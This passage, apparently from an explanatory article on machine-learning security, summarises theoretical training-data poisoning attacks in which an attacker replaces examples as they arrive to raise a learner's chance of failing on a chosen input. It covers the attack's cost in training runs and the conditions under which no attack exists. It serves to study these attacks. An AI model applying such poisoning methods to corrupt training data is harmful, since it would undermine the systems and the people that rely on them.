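That attacker has to see the whole training set before choosing what to replace. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave an efficient version of the attack that runs as the data arrive, so the attacker decides whether to replace each example knowing only the earlier ones. Etesami and colleagues improved the procedure, which now needs at most 679 replacements on average in this case and remains efficient for failures whose probability is as low as a fixed power of 1/m.

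Each test in this procedure is a complete training run. At 40,000 runs per estimate, going through 50,000 examples would take at least two billion runs, which is impractical for a large network. An attacker who understands how the learner responds to particular examples might need far fewer, but the theorems don't cover that case.

The undesirable result can also be an overall error rate above some threshold, but only if ordinary training already produces such a rate with non-negligible probability. The attack is therefore compatible with defences that limit a classifier's overall error when some of the training data are malicious. If a learner labels the chosen test input correctly after training on any set of correctly labelled examples, there are no bad training sets and the argument does not yield an attack.
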